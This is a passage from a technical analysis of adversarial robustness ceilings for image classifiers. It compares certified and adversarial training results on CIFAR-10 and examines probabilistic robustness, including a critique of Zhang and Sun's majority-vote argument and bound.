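Every test image falls into one of four groups: the network gets it wrong without an attack, an attack changes a correct answer, a verifier proves the correct answer robust, or neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds. The table gives these shares for networks of the same seven-layer type. The figures for AD-CERT come from Melis and colleagues, and the others come from Mao and colleagues. EDAC is an adversarial training method without certificates.

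| Training | ε | Clean error | Lost under attack | No successful attack, no proof | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 2/255 | 10.82% | 16.76% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 32.51% | 11.39% | 0.11% | 55.99% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 20.79% | 10.82% | 3.31% | 65.08% |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 21.05% | 36.47% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 51.49% | 13.03% | 0.20% | 35.28% |
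| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 46.31% | 17.00% | 0.85% | 35.84% |

(The interval network's clean accuracy at 2/255 is 67.49%, the same number as Zhang and Sun's ceiling, by coincidence.)

Few images remain undecided in the certified networks, so a perfect verifier would raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy by at most 3.31 points at 2/255 and 0.85 at 8/255. The largest loss comes from errors on unperturbed images. Certified training has made the networks easy to verify, but it has also made them misclassify more of these images.

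Melis and colleagues come close to isolating how much the interval term lowers accuracy, because they also trained networks with the same distillation loss but without that term. At 2/255, with the same data and architecture, adding the term lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 79.21% and accuracy under attack from 73.62% to 68.39%. At 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 77.08% to 53.69%, but the two networks may have had different teachers, because the paper lists two for this radius.

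They found a similar pattern on Tiny ImageNet when they varied the weight of the interval term between 0.05 and 0.0005. As the weight decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

One method can have higher certified accuracy than another but lower accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST, a rival distillation method, in the same set-up at 2/255. It was more accurate than AD-CERT on clean images (81.04% against 79.21%) and under attack (69.97% against 68.38%), but its certified accuracy was lower (59.80% against 65.20% for AD-CERT in that run).

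### How much is left for overlap?

We can split AD-CERT's clean error into the error after ordinary training, the increase with adversarial training and the further increase with certified training:

| Part of the clean error | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.73 points | 8.73 points |
| Increase with EDAC | 2.09 points | 12.32 points |
| Further increase with AD-CERT | 9.97 points | 25.26 points |
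| Total | 20.79 points | 46.31 points |

Overlap doesn't explain the last increase if the EDAC networks are as robust as they appear. At the same ε, they have higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than the AD-CERT networks. A trade-off forces a classifier to give up clean accuracy only in return for more robustness, and the AD-CERT networks have less of both.

The weak point in this comparison is that attacks can miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robust accuracy. For the EDAC networks' true robust accuracy to be lower than AD-CERT's certified accuracy, the overestimate would have to be more than seven percentage points at 2/255 and more than six at 8/255.

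At 2/255, certificates alone show that overlap can account for at most about 9 of AD-CERT's 21 points of clean error. The smoothed classifier that Carlini and colleagues built with a diffusion model has a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certifies about 69% of images at the equivalent L2 radius, beating AD-CERT on both measures. If we also trust attack results, the limit falls to 6.3 points. The large network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and resists attacks on 73.71% of images at 8/255, and therefore on at least as many at 2/255.

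No certified classifier gives a similar limit at 8/255, so the evidence there comes from attacks. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at that radius is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, and its clean accuracy is only 54.84%. AutoAttack would have to have missed adversarial examples for about 38% of all test images for Bartoldson and colleagues' network to be less robust than AD-CERT's. If it missed fewer, overlap explains at most 6.3 of AD-CERT's 46.3 points of clean error at this radius too. Some of those 6.3 points may be Bayes error, which no training method can remove.

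These limits hold for the robustness that networks have reached so far. A classifier closer to the ceiling might have to lose more clean accuracy, but nobody has measured how much.

Overlap could explain a larger part of the missing robust accuracy. AD-CERT fails to certify 35% of images at 2/255 and 64% at 8/255. If the ceilings on robust accuracy are at least 80% and 74%, as attacks suggest, overlap accounts for at most 20 of the 35 points and 26 of the 64. The true shares could be much smaller. The only direct sign of overlap is the 7.3% of test images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged unrecognisable after an attack at 8/255.

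## Does a weaker guarantee raise the ceiling?

Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if even one perturbation within ε changes the classifier's answer. Probabilistic robustness allows some perturbations to change it. In their second paper, Zhang and Sun call an input (x, y) probabilistically robust if the classifier answers y at x and gives a different answer on at most a fraction κ of the perturbation set. With κ = 0.1, up to one random perturbation in ten may change the answer. Probabilistic robust accuracy is the share of labelled inputs that are probabilistically robust.

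### Between the robust ceiling and the Bayes limit

The definition already limits where the new ceiling can lie. An input that is robust in the strict sense is also probabilistically robust, whatever κ is. An input that meets the condition for one κ also meets it for any larger κ. And the classifier must still be right about the unperturbed input. So for every classifier,

robust accuracy ≤ probabilistic robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

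The best achievable values are ordered the same way, so the new ceiling lies between the robust ceiling and one minus the Bayes error. It never falls as κ grows.

In the earlier example of touching classes, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the label changes at 0.5, and ε = 0.1. For an input at distance t from 0.5, a share (ε − t)/(2ε) of the perturbations crosses the boundary. This share is at most κ when t is at least ε(1 − 2κ). With κ = 0.1, only inputs within 0.08 of the boundary fail, so the classifier that switches at 0.5 has a probabilistic robust accuracy of 84%, compared with a robust accuracy of 80%. Its probabilistic robust accuracy rises to 90% with κ = 0.25 and approaches 100% as κ approaches one half.

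In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed training for this goal, but they don't require the right answer at x itself. In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out that a misclassified input then goes unpenalized if it sits in a thin region of wrong answers. They add the requirement back, as Zhang and Sun do. With or without it, the upper limit of one minus the Bayes error holds if κ is below one half, because only one class can be predicted on more than half of a perturbation set, so at most one label can count as correct at each input.

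### The majority-vote rule

Zhang and Sun argue that an optimal classifier always gives the answer that is most common in the surrounding perturbation set. Their proof compares two possible answers at x while holding the neighbours' votes fixed. But those votes are the classifier's own answers, and x is also a neighbour of other inputs, so changing the answers in a region changes the votes around it.

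A small example shows that the rule can fail. Suppose the only inputs are a cat at 0 and a dog at 10, with ε = 1 and κ = 0.1. A classifier answers "cat" from −1 to 1, except between 0.05 and 0.15 on either side of zero, and answers "dog" everywhere else. The two gaps make up 10% of the cat's perturbation set, so both inputs are probabilistically robust and no classifier does better. But inside the gaps, the classifier's answer differs from the vote.

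Replacing every answer with the majority vote closes the gaps, but it also switches the points between 0.8 and 1 on either side to "dog", because their neighbours include both the gaps and the region beyond 1. The classifier then mislabels 20% of the cat's perturbation set, and probabilistic robust accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

Bungert and colleagues describe another case in which the optimal classifier isn't unique. If two inputs with different labels have overlapping perturbation sets, infinitely many classifiers can be optimal, including some that alternate between the two labels throughout the overlap.

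### Full robustness at a smaller radius

From the vote rule, Zhang and Sun conclude that an optimal classifier is fully robust at every probabilistically robust input, but within a smaller radius. For L∞ perturbations in n dimensions, they give this radius as

r = ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

With κ = 0.1, r is 0.55ε in two dimensions and about 0.0005ε in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

As a statement about every optimal classifier, this is false. In the cat-and-dog example r is 0.8, but the nearest "dog" answer is only 0.05 from the cat. The resulting limit on accuracy is nevertheless correct, and we can prove it without the vote:

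1. Take two probabilistically robust inputs with different answers. At any point that their perturbation sets share, the classifier's answer is wrong for at least one of them.
2. Each input tolerates wrong answers on a share κ of its set, so the sets can overlap by at most 2κ of their volume.
3. Two boxes with sides of 2ε that differ by at most s in every coordinate overlap by at least (1 − s/2ε)ⁿ. The two inputs must therefore be at least 2r apart.
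4. A second classifier can then give each of these inputs its own answer everywhere within any radius below r, and it is fully robust at all of them.

The probabilistic ceiling at radius ε is therefore no higher than the robust ceiling at any radius below r. For the touching classes, r is 0.08, and the probabilistic ceiling at ε equals the robust ceiling at r, which is 84%.

For images, the limit is almost uninformative. At ε = 2/255, r is about a thousandth of one brightness level. Any two different stored images differ by at least one whole level somewhere, so only identical images can conflict at that radius. The limit is then one minus the Bayes error, the same limit that applies to clean accuracy.

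A tiny r doesn't guarantee a high ceiling, though. If the touching classes have 3,072 independent coordinates and the label still depends only on the first, the limit from r rises to 99.99%, but the true ceiling stays at 84%. When an input moves by just under 0.16 along the first coordinate, its new perturbation set still overlaps more than a fifth of the original set. We can pair lower and upper inputs at that distance, and every classifier must fail on one member of each pair.

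High dimension helps when random perturbations barely move inputs towards the decision boundary. Robey and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with L2 perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball. For the best linear classifier, they proved that the gap between the probabilistic robust error and the Bayes error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A random perturbation is spread over all d dimensions, whereas an adversary can move the input the full radius towards the boundary.

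Their formula gives the following errors for the earlier bell curves, with class means 4 apart, a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and ε = 0.5:

| Requirement | Error in 1 dimension | Error in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the unperturbed input | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| Correct on 90% of perturbations | 5.48% | about 2.34% |
| Correct on all perturbations | 6.68% | 6.68% |

The effect of κ on the ceiling for photographs thus depends on the shape of the class boundaries. If a few colour values distinguish two classes, random L∞ noise still changes those values by up to ε. If thousands of values distinguish them, most of the noise cancels out.

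### Measured accuracy at κ = 0.1

Zhang and Sun trained networks in three ways and measured their probabilistic robust accuracy before and after a vote over 100 perturbed copies. For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 2/255:

| Training | Before voting | After voting |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 76.07% | 81.38% |
| Randomised smoothing | 87.98% | 88.95% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 90.63% | 90.77% |

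Voting also helped in all nine comparisons on Moons, Chan and FashionMNIST. It seems to be a useful heuristic for trained networks, whose predictions rarely form patterns like the one in the cat-and-dog example.

They report that the best CIFAR-10 result is 0.2 points below their theoretical bound, which puts the bound at about 91%. They calculated the bound by applying the ceiling formula from their first paper (Equation 27) to the smaller radius r, so it has the faults described earlier. At such a small r, the formula should give almost exactly the Bayes error of the estimated density. A bound of 91% implies an error of about 9%, but the clean accuracy of existing networks makes a Bayes error above 2.4% very unlikely. The difference most likely comes from the density estimate.

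Results from another benchmark contradict the 91% bound more directly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks trained with 13 methods. Its probabilistic scores cover only the test images that a network classifies correctly before any perturbation, so multiplying a score by clean accuracy gives the probabilistic robust accuracy over all test images. The table shows this accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks of the same type, with κ = 0.1 and an L∞ radius of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

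| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on correctly classified images | Probabilistic robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 95.04% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 97.78% | 92.1% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.13% | 85.6% | 44.01% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.05% | 83.0% | 46.34% |

The network trained on random noise exceeds the 91% bound by about one percentage point, or four standard errors on 10,000 images, even though its radius is nearly four times larger. By Zhang and Sun's argument, increasing ε increases r and so can't raise the bound.

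The calculation also changes the ranking of the networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and it does give higher scores on correctly classified images. But it causes so many errors on unperturbed images that both networks trained without it do better over the whole test set. The score on correctly classified images is appropriate for measuring stability alone, but a ceiling concerns all inputs, so the score over the whole test set is the relevant one here.

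AT-PR, introduced in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2025), is a compromise between the two approaches that adapts adversarial training to the weaker goal. The method uses several attacks to find adversarial examples, then trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of misclassified inputs. Each training epoch takes about five times as long as in ordinary adversarial training in the PRBench comparison.

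The weaker guarantee does not protect against an adversary who can choose the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Robey and colleagues' network correctly classified at least 90% of sampled perturbations for 91.45% of test images, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%. The guarantee suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if they resemble the distribution used to define the guarantee.

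### A radius that shrinks near class boundaries

Another option is to keep the requirement strict but give each input its own radius. If the radius at each x is too small to reach a point where the most probable class changes, the Bayes classifier's prediction is constant within it, so the ceiling is one minus the Bayes error. This raises the ceiling from 80% to 100% for the touching classes and from 50% to 60% in the example with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4.

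But the inputs that caused the failures now have little protection. For the touching classes, an input at 0.49 gets a radius below 0.01. Only 80% of inputs keep the original radius of 0.1, and the other 20%, which used to count as errors, now have a smaller guaranteed radius.

The true boundary is also unknown, so the radii have to come from the data or the application. Taking them from the classifier's own boundary would make robust accuracy equal clean accuracy for any network, because every classifier is robust up to the point where its answer changes. Estimating the radii from photographs is as hard as estimating the ceiling.

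### Abstaining or returning several labels

Letting a classifier abstain near a boundary doesn't raise the ceiling if every abstention counts as an error. Suppose instead that the classifier must label the unperturbed input correctly, but may either give that label or abstain on perturbed versions. A cat image and a dog image then conflict only if they lie within ε of each other, because the classifier can abstain at the midpoint between them but not on either image itself.

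Abstention reduces the conflict distance from 2ε to ε, which has the same effect on the ceiling as halving the radius. With ε = 0.1, the ceiling for the touching classes rises from 80% to 90%. A classifier reaches it by answering "lower" below 0.45 and "upper" above 0.55 and abstaining in between. An adversary can't make it give a wrong answer on any input it originally answered, but can make it abstain on every input between 0.35 and 0.65. In a system that always needs an answer, a forced abstention may be as harmful as a forced error.

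A weaker guarantee lets a classifier return several labels and requires only that the true one is among them. For the touching classes, a classifier can meet this guarantee for every input and every permitted perturbation by returning both labels from 0.4 to 0.6 and one label elsewhere. Accuracy in this weaker sense can even exceed the limit set by the Bayes error. In the example with a 90/10 split everywhere, returning both "cat" and "dog" always includes the true label.

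A classifier that returned every possible label would also always include the correct one, so coverage means little unless we know how many labels it returns. The touching-classes classifier returns a single label for 80% of unperturbed inputs. Under attack, only the 60% of inputs below 0.3 or above 0.7 are certain to keep a single label.

### Changing what counts as the right answer

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, keep the whole perturbation set but change the target. Adversarial training usually compares the network's class probabilities at a perturbed input x′ with the true posterior at the original input x. They compare them with the true posterior at x′ instead:

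new robust error = E[max over x′ of KL(p(·|x′) ‖ q(·|x′))],

where p is the true posterior, q is the network's estimate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two agree. The true posterior has an error of zero under this definition, so it is both the most accurate and the most robust answer. Under the usual definition, it generally isn't the most robust, because the target at x′ is the posterior somewhere else.

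If we count only the predicted class, the Bayes classifier also has zero error, because we compare its prediction with the most probable class rather than the label that occurred. This removes the whole ceiling, including the part due to Bayes error. Like the alternative definition that Pydi and Jog discuss, this criterion no longer guarantees that an input keeps its original label.

Pang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because it is reasonable to assume that the most probable class is constant within each perturbation set. The two definitions then agree on predicted classes. But under that assumption, inputs with different most probable classes are more than 2ε apart, and the usual ceiling is already one minus the Bayes error. The new definition therefore raises the ceiling only where the assumption fails. It also requires a posterior at every perturbed picture,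 including those that the data distribution never produces.

The redefinition did lead to a better training method. Because the true posterior is unknown, Pang and colleagues derived bounds relating the new error to the usual one, which led them to replace the KL divergence with a squared error. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this change raised the clean accuracy of a small TRADES network from 81.47% to 83.50%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack stayed about the same (49.14% and 49.44%). They measured robustness in the usual way, so the gain doesn't depend on the new definition. The loss function, not class overlap, therefore caused some of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. Pang and colleagues still found a trade-off, which they attribute to limited training data.
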